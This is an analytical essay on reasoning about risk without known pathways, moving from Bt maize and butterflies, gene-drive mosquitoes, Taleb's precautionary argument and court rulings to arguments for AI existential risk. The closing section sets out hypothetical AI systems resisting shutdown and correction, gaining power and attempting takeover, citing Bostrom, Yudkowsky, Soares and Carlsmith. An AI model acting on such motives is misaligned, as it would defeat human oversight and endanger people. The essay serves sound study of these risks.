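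The next question was how many caterpillars would eat a harmful dose. Twenty-nine American and Canadian scientists studied it over two summers and published their results together in 2001. USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Butterflies and Bt corn* summarises what they found:

- **Dose.** Pollen from the three common types of Bt maize had clear effects only above 1,000 grains per square centimetre of leaf. Milkweed inside maize fields averaged 171 grains, and milkweed two metres outside averaged 14.
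- **Timing.** Maize sheds pollen for seven to ten days a year. The share of young caterpillars feeding at that time averaged 62 percent in Ontario, 40 percent in Minnesota and Wisconsin, 20 percent in Maryland and 15 percent in Iowa.
- **Place.** Only some monarchs grow up in or near maize fields.

To these, Sears, Hellmich and colleagues (2001), in *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations*, added the share of maize that was Bt, which was then 19 percent. The risk estimate comes from multiplying fractions of this kind. Suppose, to invent two of them, that half the monarchs in Minnesota feed in maize fields and that 1 percent of the leaves there carry a harmful dose. The share of caterpillars harmed is then

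0.5 × 0.40 × 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.00038, or about 1 in 2,600

Sears and colleagues judged the actual effect negligible. *A mathematical model of exposure of non-target Lepidoptera to Bt-maize pollen* (Perry, Devos and colleagues, 2010) cites the Sears group's estimate that the average chance of exposure was below 0.1 percent in a region with half of the eastern monarchs' breeding habitat.

In the invented example, 3.8 percent of caterpillars encounter some Bt pollen, and counting only those that receive a harmful dose reduces that share a hundredfold. The result therefore depends heavily on the 1,000-grain threshold, which did not hold for every kind of Bt maize. An early type called Event 176 had effects at only 10 grains, so almost any leaf in the field could carry a harmful dose. It never covered more than 2 percent of the maize area, but in the example it gives 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.02, or 1 in 250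 caterpillars, about ten times the figure for all the other Bt maize together. The company selling it did not try to renew its registration in 2001.

The threshold also came from experiments in which caterpillars ate pollen for no more than five days. In *Effects on monarch butterfly larvae*, Dively, Rose and colleagues (2004) exposed caterpillars to pollen for as long as the maize shed it, at densities normally found in fields, and 23.7 percent fewer became adults. In the example, replacing the 1 percent with 23.7 percent raises the share harmed from 0.04 to 0.9 percent. Dively and colleagues themselves estimated additional deaths of 0.6 percent across the Corn Belt, the main maize-growing region.

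That figure is still small, but for a different reason. In 2001 one step, the harmful dose, seemed almost never to happen. By 2004 every step was known to happen, and the risk was low only because several moderate fractions multiplied to a small number. One of those fractions depends on how much Bt maize farmers plant. If all maize were Bt, the figure in the example would be about five times higher. The estimate therefore needs revising as planting changes, which would not be necessary if one of the steps were impossible.

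The field studies also corrected an assumption about where monarchs lay their eggs. According to USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Q&A*, scientists had expected them to use milkweed at the edges of fields, but found many eggs inside, where the pollen is thickest. Wolt (2003) had calculated from published data that the risk of death was negligible at least one metre from the field, but this result did not cover caterpillars among the maize.

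### Gene-drive mosquitoes

Maize pollen mostly falls within a few metres of the field, but biologists design gene drives to spread. An ordinary gene has an even chance of passing to each offspring. In the cells that make eggs and sperm, a gene drive produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. As a result, well over half of the offspring inherit the drive.

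*Systematic identification of plausible pathways to potential harm via problem formulation* (Connolly, Mumford and colleagues, 2021) assessed a gene drive for the mosquitoes that carry malaria in West Africa. The drive disrupts a gene that females need. Females with one copy of the drive are usually fertile and pass it on, while those with two copies are sterile and cannot bite. As the drive spreads, more females inherit two copies and the population shrinks, as has already happened in laboratory cages.

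Nobody had released the mosquito, so the team assessed a simulated release. 5,000 males carrying the drive would go into 1 percent of the settlements in an area of a million square kilometres every year for six years. The team took its protection goals from earlier workshops in Africa and derived eight kinds of harm from them. It divided these harms into 46 pathways, 20 of them to human health, 16 to animal health, 8 to biodiversity and 2 to water quality. More than half end in the spread of disease. In one of these, the drive might change a mosquito's anatomy so that it bites more often.

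For each pathway, the team wrote risk hypotheses and a plan to test them with experiments, models or published studies. The paper covers only this planning stage, and later stages of the assessment would determine whether the hypotheses hold. *Recommendations for environmental risk assessment of gene drive applications* came out of workshops that continued this work.

Some pathways look much harder to settle than others. Biologists can measure in a laboratory whether modified mosquitoes bite more or carry more parasites. But in eight of the 46 pathways, according to the team's table, exposure grows as the gene drive succeeds. For example, another disease-carrying mosquito might move into the space left by the first, or people might lose their immunity to malaria while it is rare and suffer more than before if it returns. Cage experiments include neither competing species nor human communities,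 so researchers must rely on models and on what happened after other mosquito-control campaigns.

Connolly and colleagues note that most of these eight harms could follow any successful campaign against mosquitoes, including one that uses insecticide. The World Health Organization has a framework for testing modified mosquitoes in stages. Other researchers have proposed that mosquitoes in the first field trials should do no more harm to people than wild mosquitoes do, and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional control does. *Means and ends of effective global risk assessments for genetic pest management*, which draws on UN guidance from 2016, argues that problem formulation should work equally well for any new organism, whatever technique produced it.

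The comparison with insecticide holds for the kinds of harm but less well for stopping them. A health ministry can stop spraying, whereas the drive is designed to persist. Assessors can test a modified crop in the laboratory, then on a small plot and then on a farm, and halt if something goes wrong. A self-sustaining drive may spread beyond a small trial, so assessors need more of the evidence before the first release, when the most difficult pathways are still the hardest to test.

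### Who decides what is plausible

Assessors, who are often close to the developers, list only the pathways they consider plausible. Austin Burt, one of Connolly's co-authors, has led Target Malaria, the non-profit consortium that is developing the mosquito. A sceptic of the technology could reasonably ask whether a different group would have listed different pathways.

*Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission* reports that consultations in four African regions produced very similar protection goals and pathways to an earlier workshop in Virginia. The organisers inferred that their choice of participants was unlikely to have made them miss an important pathway. The similarity does suggest that nationality made little difference. But the consultations also briefed participants on gene-drive research, and people who learn about a technology from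 the same experts may overlook the same things. Participants agreed on six broad pathways, whereas Connolly's team found 46 when it studied one particular mosquito, so the effort put into the search seems to matter a good deal.

The data draw the same suspicion, because companies that want approval supply much of the evidence. A biotechnology industry group and the Department of Agriculture each paid half of the $200,000 in American grants for the monarch research. The committee that awarded the grants included a Monsanto employee and a member of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Independent experts reviewed the papers. Devos and colleagues recommend common quality standards so that others can repeat a company's studies. A written pathway also helps, because critics can challenge a particular number.

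For example, in a dispute over European butterflies, Perry and colleagues estimated how many peacock and red admiral caterpillars would die from the pollen of MON 810, a Bt maize grown in Spain. Several of the team worked at EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. One published estimate of how steeply deaths rise with dose implied fewer than one death in a billion caterpillars, even inside the field. The team used a much flatter curve as a worst case, and their equation then gives about 3 percent of caterpillars dying at the field's edge. After allowing for timing, rain and the share of land under Bt maize, they still found fewer than one death in 1,572 caterpillars.

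Others questioned the amount of pollen. *Accumulation and variability of maize pollen deposition on leaves* reports that pollen measured on five wild plant species was considerably denser and patchier than assessors had assumed. Patchiness matters because a young caterpillar eats only a small part of a leaf. If a leaf averages 170 grains per square centimetre but all of them lie on a tenth of its surface, a caterpillar feeding there encounters 1,700 per square centimetre. Members of the same team also criticised EFSA's estimates directly in 2017. In *Response to Kruse-Plass et al. (2017)*, Perry and his co-authors replied that the critics had misunderstood the general issues, and answered their claims one by one.

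EFSA still recommends leaving 20 metres between MON 810 and protected habitats where sensitive butterflies may live, because its modelling indicates that the pollen could endanger a species extremely sensitive to the toxin. EFSA's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* calls this risk largely hypothetical, since nobody has identified such a species, but adds that few data exist on species that are not pests. The monitoring report under assessment contained no information on whether farmers leave this distance.

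## The view that possible ruin justifies precaution without a pathway

EFSA's 20-metre strip takes up a little farmland to protect butterflies that nobody has identified. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go much further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, calling for "severe limits" on modified crops in general. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare disasters, and his four co-authors do not set out how a crop would cause a global catastrophe, but they argue that society should not wait to find out.

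Their rule is one version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established a harm. Governments adopted the most familiar version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, and they can satisfy it by doing fairly little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens.

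Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter version of the precautionary rule, in which anyone who proposes an action with a suspected risk of severe public harm must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and opponents do not have to prove anything. This version is also narrower, because it is decisive only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. Taleb and colleagues leave local harms, however large, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

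### Ruin and repetition

The argument starts from a gambler who bets until the money runs out. Someone who has lost everything cannot go on playing, so a long series of good bets does not make up for one ruinous one. If each trial carries a chance of ruin p, and the trials are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but the chance of surviving it 1,000 times is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving it 5,000 times is below 1 percent. However small the risk, the chance of survival keeps falling as the risk is repeated. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

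They also argue from the size of the loss. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Ruin lasts forever, so they count its harm as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk.

Society also cannot wait for evidence, because nobody could correct anything after global ruin. By contrast, engineers could study and correct the defect that made the shutdown relays of a West German reactor fail together.

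For these reasons, Taleb and colleagues do not require a pathway to justify precaution. They think analysts can tell whether harm could spread by studying how closely the parts of a system depend on each other, even if they cannot say what the harm would be. The financial crash of 2008 is one of their examples. Banks had become more dependent on each other during two decades of calm that misled people who relied on past data. An observer who noticed the dependence could have worried about a chain of failures without knowing which bank would fail first.

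They also argue that people who doubt a scientific model should want more caution. If climate models are unreliable, for example, the worst outcomes may be worse than the models predict. This limited point seems right, because not knowing about a chain of events does not make it less likely.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula holds only if p stays the same in every trial and is above zero. If people learn as they go, so that the chance of ruin starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with each trial, the chances add up to no more than 2 in 1,000 however long the series lasts. The chance of surviving all of it is then about 99.8 percent. The learning has to be quick, because if the chance falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, 1 in 3,000 and so on, ruin is still certain in the end. Even then, the chance of surviving the first million trials is about 98.6 percent, so the eventual certainty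 of ruin may be of very little use to a government planning for the next few centuries.

The trials may also depend on a single unknown fact. A biologist might think there is a 90 percent chance that modified crops are harmless and a 10 percent chance that each new one has a 1 in 100 chance of causing ruin. For the first crop, the overall chance of ruin is again 1 in 1,000. But after 1,000 crops the chance of survival is about 90 percent rather than 37 percent, because if the crops are harmless, planting more of them does no damage. A 10 percent chance of ruin is still appalling, but it comes mostly from not knowing whether the crops are harmless, and research could reduce that uncertainty.

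After 100 crops without a disaster, the biologist should also lower the estimated chance that they are dangerous from 10 to about 4 percent. Taleb and colleagues would object that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe. But a player of Russian roulette knows that the gun is loaded, while the dispute over modified crops is about whether they can cause a disaster at all.

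Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are practically zero. Life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so they see no need to worry that scratching one's nose might set off events that end it. A new technology has no such record, so they need another way to tell a genuine risk from an imaginary one. Critics have asked whether their reasoning would require precautions against the Loch Ness monster, since nobody has proved that it does not exist. Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster could do harm only in Loch Ness. This reply does not address what to do about an equally far-fetched monster that could harm everyone.

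Treating ruin as an infinite loss makes this problem worse, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin then counts as much as an even chance. A safety measure that reduced the risk from an even chance to one in a trillion would have no value. A new technology might also reduce some other risk of ruin, such as a pandemic, and its benefit would then be infinite too. The philosophers Neil Manson and Sven Ove Hansson have similarly objected that, for most choices, people can imagine either option leading to catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that governments should remove the source of a threat rather than add new technology to fight it, because the technology may have side effects. It is simpler to treat the loss as enormous but finite. The argument for caution is then still strong, but it depends on how likely ruin is, which people need evidence to judge.

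### Why crops and not reactors

Taleb and colleagues classify genetically modified crops as a ruin risk and nuclear power in small quantities as a local one. A meltdown can do terrible damage, they argue, but the damage does not reproduce itself, and experts have studied it at length. They would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power in large quantities too, and they leave the boundary between small and large to "direct analysis". Taleb discloses a fee for lecturing to the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 2011.

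Much of that expert study consisted of writing down accident sequences, so the comparison's reassuring conclusion about nuclear power depends on pathways. Someone who knew only that reactors contain long-lived poisons and that winds can carry them around the globe might well have called the risk systemic. The classification also depends on whether nuclear power includes uranium enrichment, because plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and the harm from a nuclear war would not be local.

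Proponents of this view make an ecological argument and a health argument against modified crops. The plants can breed with wild ones, and nobody can then separate the two. People also eat these crops almost everywhere, and in 2014 nearly 90 percent of American maize and 94 percent of American soybeans were modified. Proponents say conventional breeders change plants gradually and locally, so a harmful variety dies out before it spreads, whereas genetic engineers can put an untried gene into a crop that farmers then plant across a continent.

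The argument that harm can spread widely is persuasive. If hundreds of millions of people eat the same maize, they are all exposed to any toxin that assessors missed, much as two reactor pumps are exposed to the mistakes of one maintenance crew. But a change can be permanent without being ruinous. If a weedkiller-tolerance gene escaped permanently into a weed, farmers would lose one way of controlling that weed. That would be ruinous only if more steps followed, for example if the weed overran staple crops on every continent and nothing else controlled it. Taleb and colleagues do not supply such steps for any crop, and their evidence that the harm would destroy what it reached is much weaker than their evidence that it can spread.

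The category of genetically modified organisms is also very broad. By the paper's criterion, the gene-drive mosquito deserves far more caution than Bt maize. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of planting one variety everywhere with the nineteenth-century potato famine, but those potatoes were conventionally bred. They accept that planting a single crop over large areas is a concern in itself, and argue that genetic engineering makes it much worse.

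### Keeping out fanciful threats

Philosophers who defend precaution have tried to limit it to threats worth taking seriously. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner proposed a "core" principle under which people who cannot assign reliable probabilities to outcomes should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. He restricts this to cases when the other options could have unacceptable outcomes and people care little about what they might gain beyond the safe option. The outcomes considered must also be realistic.

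Maximin would be useless without the last condition, because it compares options only by their worst outcomes. Suppose a government has to approve or refuse a drought-resistant wheat. The worst realistic outcome is a stubborn weed if it approves and a failed harvest if it refuses, so the rule favours approval. If someone adds a story in which the wheat poisons all the soil on earth, the rule favours refusal, however absurd the story is.

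Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. They still have to decide which threats are realistic. Probability cannot be the test, because the principle is meant for cases in which nobody has a reliable estimate of it. A partial pathway seems the natural substitute. A threat could count as realistic if somebody can state the main steps leading to harm, some evidence supports at least a few of them, and none contradicts what scientists know. Taleb and colleagues would then have to explain how a crop might cause ruin, but they would not have to prove each step or estimate its probability.

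Others doubt that a single rule can define precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that the precautions people take in navigation match common intuitions better than maximin does, and that nobody can rank these precautions from weak to strong.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, accepts that different situations call for different versions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Steel's book, explains that each version combines a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. The versions above differ in all three:

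| Version | Harm | What people must know | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage | That a threat exists, without full certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| Taleb and colleagues | Ruin that spreads | Enough to suspect it, with no near-certainty of safety | Do not go ahead |
| Gardiner | An unacceptable outcome | That it is realistic, without reliable probabilities | Choose the least bad worst case |

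Steel then chooses among versions by proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. A rule against anything that might conceivably cause mass death would forbid a new crop because it might be toxic, and would also forbid banning the crop because the ban might cause famine. Anyone using the rule would have to demand more evidence of harm until the rule no longer forbids both. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions. If a 20-metre strip protects butterflies as well as a ban on Bt maize would, the strip is the more efficient choice.

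Taleb and colleagues respond to the concern about famine by blaming hunger on bad economic and farm policy. They say that the American maize used for ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. If they are right, a ban on modified crops might pass the consistency test. But it would pass because of evidence about hunger, which critics can check, rather than the mere possibility of ruin.

Read, one of the co-authors, would resist making precaution depend so much on evidence. He argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that when there is no limit to how bad a threat could be, precaution is often necessary in its own right rather than a second-best to full scientific confidence. That is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it is less help in choosing between two threats when there is hardly any evidence for either.

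### European courts

Judges have had to draw this line because companies and farmers sue when governments ban their products. In the *Pfizer* case, the company challenged an EU ban on adding one of its antibiotics to animal feed. The concern was that antibiotic resistance would pass from animals to humans, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

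*Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's rulings, quotes passages holding that authorities do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real. But they must assess the risk before acting, and cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The chain in *Pfizer* was incomplete, but each link could be stated: bacteria in livestock become resistant, the resistance reaches bacteria that infect people, and doctors lose a drug. The case is also awkward for Taleb and colleagues, who exempt antibiotics from their rule if they are used on a local scale, because resistant bacteria spread. Their paper includes resistant bacteria in its table of medical side effects.

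The next year the European Court of Justice applied almost the same test to modified food in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia*. Italy had suspended trade in foods from several kinds of modified maize. The court held that a member state could not use the emergency clause in the novel foods law on the basis of suppositions that scientists had not yet verified. The state first needed a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed.

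A third case concerned MON 810, the Bt maize in the butterfly dispute, which the European Commission had authorised in 1998. In 2013 Italy asked the Commission to prohibit its cultivation, citing new studies by two Italian institutes. EFSA reviewed the request, and the Commission found no new evidence that would justify emergency measures. Italy banned the maize anyway and prosecuted Giorgio Fidenato and other farmers who planted it in 2014. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *Member States may not adopt emergency measures regarding genetically modified food* (2017), a member state may take emergency measures against an authorised modified crop only if it is evident that the crop is likely to pose a serious risk. The precautionary principle alone is not enough, because the crop has already passed a full scientific assessment. If such a risk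 is evident and the Commission fails to act after a warning, the state may act on its own.

Under the court's approach, the burden of proof shifts at approval. Before approval, the company has to supply an assessment. Afterwards, a government that wants an emergency ban has to show a serious risk. Taleb and colleagues would leave the burden on the company for much longer, because they think only a very long history can show that a systemic change is safe. The court's approach is reasonable if the first assessment was thorough. But assessors can miss things, as American regulators did when they left out the monarch butterfly in 1995, and somebody then has to find the omission without the company's data or budget.

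*Emergency Measures Against GMOs*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that recent changes in EU law leave member states much freer to ban cultivation for reasons other than scientific risk. Italy could now ban the cultivation of a crop without arguing that it is dangerous.

### American environmental reviews

The main American dispute was about what agencies have to study. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine a project's environmental effects before approving it, but does not require any particular decision. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, wrote the regulations on how agencies should comply.

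Until 1986 these regulations required a worst-case analysis whenever important information was missing or too expensive to obtain. The council gave the example of a power station whose cooling water intake would draw in an unknown number of young fish, where the agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery. That year the council replaced this requirement with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence on "reasonably foreseeable" harms. Agencies still had to cover unlikely catastrophes, provided that credible evidence supported the analysis and it was "not based on pure conjecture". This rule is close to the realistic-possibility test, and it requires evidence about the harm but not a figure for its likelihood.

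The Ninth Circuit case *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) tested this view at a nuclear site. The owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California wanted to store up to 140 casks of spent fuel there. A local group and the Sierra Club asked the NRC to study the effects of a terrorist attack. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that nobody could determine its probability, that the law no longer required worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security information.

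The federal appeals court rejected all four reasons. It asked whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative", a test it had used in 1988 to excuse the Air Force from studying whether an emergency radio network would make nuclear war more likely. The NRC could not credibly describe terrorism that way while conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against it. Since 1977 the agency had also required plants to prepare for a defined attack, specifying the attackers' number, weapons and tactics.

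The judges held that analysts can work out likely methods of attack, weak points and possible releases of radiation without knowing how likely an attack is. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the NRC could fill in the table of scenarios and leave the likelihood column blank. The judges also distinguished this from a worst-case analysis, since the groups wanted to know the range of likely effects if an attack succeeded, not only the most extreme. The most useful part of the ruling seems to be its point that uncertainty about whether someone will start a chain of events doesn't justify ignoring the consequences.

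The Third Circuit disagreed in a case about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), it held that the effects of an attack were too speculative and remote to count as caused by the plant's relicensing. The NRC then studied terrorism only for projects within the Ninth Circuit's territory, which includes California but not New Jersey.

Even in California, the review changed little. An agency that has to examine a scenario can still conclude that it is not significant. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment for Diablo Canyon, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to it in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011). The court later accepted the Navy's study of terrorism at a site in San Diego in *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. USDOD*.

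The 1986 wording is no longer in force, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the council to propose withdrawing its regulations. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all of them, effective 11 April, partly because the council concluded that it might lack the authority to bind other agencies. The council issued the final rule on 8 January 2026.

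NEPA itself still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. But the sentence that expressly covered improbable catastrophes is gone, so agencies can more easily argue that a rare disaster is not foreseeable. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what their reviews cover. In July 2026 another appeals court rejected a complaint that the NRC had paid too little attention to how ageing parts and climate change affect the risk of core damage, as ExchangeMonitor's *D.C. Circuit rejects Beyond Nuclear challenge to NRC renewal process* (2026) reports.

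That month the NRC proposed its own new rules, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of the agency's environmental reviews in decades. They would limit "effects" to those with a reasonable connection to radiological health and safety or to the common defence and security. The attorneys general of 14 states objected in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026) that the law covers all reasonably foreseeable effects. The new definition would exclude dust and noise, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *NRC Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026). A radioactive release after an attack would apparently still count as an effect, so the definition alone would not settle the disagreement over terrorism.

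The NRC's separate proposal in June 2026 to revise its security rules might do more to change that dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the revision could let plant owners weaken their defences against attack. If the NRC relaxes its rules, it will be harder to draw the contrast the judges relied on in 2006, between the agency's strict security and its claim that attacks were speculative.

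## The view that AI danger follows from capability, whatever the pathway

The judges in the Diablo Canyon case thought analysts could work out how terrorists might attack a store of nuclear fuel. Some people who fear advanced AI believe nobody could work out how a system much more intelligent than any human would attack. They do not think this makes the danger smaller, because they believe such a system would find some way to win.

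### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Their usual example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, discuss it in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An ordinary player can easily predict that Stockfish will win but cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that as AI systems that act in the world become more intelligent, it will become harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

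Chess ratings show how safe the prediction is. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the program a rating of 3,700, against a human record of 2,882. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the rating system predicts an average score per game, counting a draw as half a win, of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With a gap of 818 points, the expected score per game is about 0.009, so the best human player on record could expect less than one point from a hundred games. The essay adds that Stockfish misjudges some positions that people read easily, which shows that a system can win reliably without being better at everything.

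The prediction works because the players have conflicting aims, one is much stronger than the other, and ability decides the game. Many players use Stockfish as a coach, and its skill is no threat to them because there is no conflict of aims. When players are closely matched, the result is uncertain. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent because greater intelligence gives so little advantage.

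Chess players can also calculate the odds from thousands of recorded games, but no such record exists for contests between humanity and a more intelligent AI. Anyone who applies the chess argument to AI therefore needs separate reasons to expect that the AI's aims would conflict with human aims, that the gap in intelligence would be wide, and that intelligence would decide the contest.

### The premises

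The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave many of those reasons in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning step by step, drawing on Bostrom and several later writers.

The argument starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. An AI system might follow its instructions just as literally.

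Whatever its final goal, the system would also have reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, a tendency Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. It could not finish its task if someone switched it off, so it would have reason to prevent that. It would also have reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone changing its goal. The next step in the argument is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A system able to improve its own intelligence would get better at improving it, and might soon leave people far behind. By the time people noticed that its goal was wrong, the system would be much better at planning than they were, and it would resist their attempts to correct it.

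Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal, so nobody can count on an intelligent system becoming kind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that this concerns only what is possible; in practice, intelligence and certain goals might still tend to occur together. Bostrom's thesis therefore does not show that an intelligent system's goals will be bad.

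Yudkowsky and Soares draw a stronger conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes their thesis that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. A superintelligence here means a system far better than people at nearly every mental task.

Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is that developers train modern systems rather than writing goals into them. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by the research group AI Impacts, likewise says that nobody knows a procedure for giving a powerful system a specific goal, and that in theory training will usually produce a different one. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's critical review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting values to be so alien that keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient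 way to satisfy those values.

The book contains a detailed story of how extinction might happen, but Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that the story is only an example. Finding a flawed step in the story therefore does not refute the argument, which is one reason critics at Mechanize, an AI company, call this sort of prediction unfalsifiable.

Put together, the two versions come to six premises:

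| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| People will build systems far more intelligent than themselves | Capability |
| The systems may improve too fast for people to keep up | Capability |
| Their goals will differ from those their developers intended | Motive |
| Almost any such goal will give them a reason to gain power and resist correction | Motive |
| They will be able to overcome human opposition | Capability and human defences |
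| People will not get a second chance after the first serious failure | Human defences |

Bostrom's argument relies more on the speed of improvement, while Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on there being no second chance. In both arguments, the danger follows from capability only if the premises about motive are also true, and the chess example assumes that they are.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about AI, considers a case in which every AI system does exactly what its user asks. A doomsday cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve gas attacks in Japan in the 1990s, could ask for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Some developers would train their systems to refuse, but others might not, and people can cheaply remove such safeguards from systems that anyone can download. The conflict in this case is between people, and the AI only makes one side more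 capable.

Nielsen's route is easier to believe in one respect, because such cults have existed. But it works only if the virus is possible and nobody stops the cult from making it. Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that governments could control the equipment for making viruses and screen orders for genetic material. This reply is about particular steps in the pathway, so the pathway still matters.

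### The first critical try

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that failing on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith defines the critical moment more precisely as the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. After that point, people may no longer be able to survive a system's attempt to seize control and learn from it.

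Developers can safely test weaker systems because those systems could not take over, but they need to know how a system will behave when it could. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) compares this problem to launching space probes. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s, knew that nobody could go and repair it, so they built it to receive new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact and could not send a correction.

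In 1993, NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably leaked and built up in the pipes during the 11-month flight, then exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test parts in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but could not reproduce 11 months without gravity. Yudkowsky accepts that they had learned a great deal from earlier missions, but it was not enough for this one.

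Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the Moon by first practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. AI developers might likewise catch a weaker system trying to take over and learn from it. Commenters on *Irretrievability* quote Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, who also expects to learn a lot from trial and error.

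Both sides therefore accept that there could be a first critical try and that experiments beforehand are useful. They disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful engineers can fail, but he chose them because they were failures, so they are weak evidence of how often such engineers fail.

One commenter asked whether an AI system would face the same problem, since its first attempt to take over might also be its last. Another replied that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them usually wins. This second commenter also doubted that a failed takeover would lead people to prevent later ones. If that is right, people would have to stop every attempt, because a single success would be enough. But this depends on what defences governments would put in place after a narrow escape, which can't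 be inferred from how intelligent the systems are.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how likely such a catastrophe was by 2070. He split the claim into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last column multiplies them as it goes down:

| Premise, by 2070 | What it concerns | Probability | Running total |
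|---|---|---|---|
| People can build affordable systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that confer it | Capability | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | Human choices | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | Motive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | Motive and human defences | 65% | 14% |
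| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | Capability and human defences | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | Values | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

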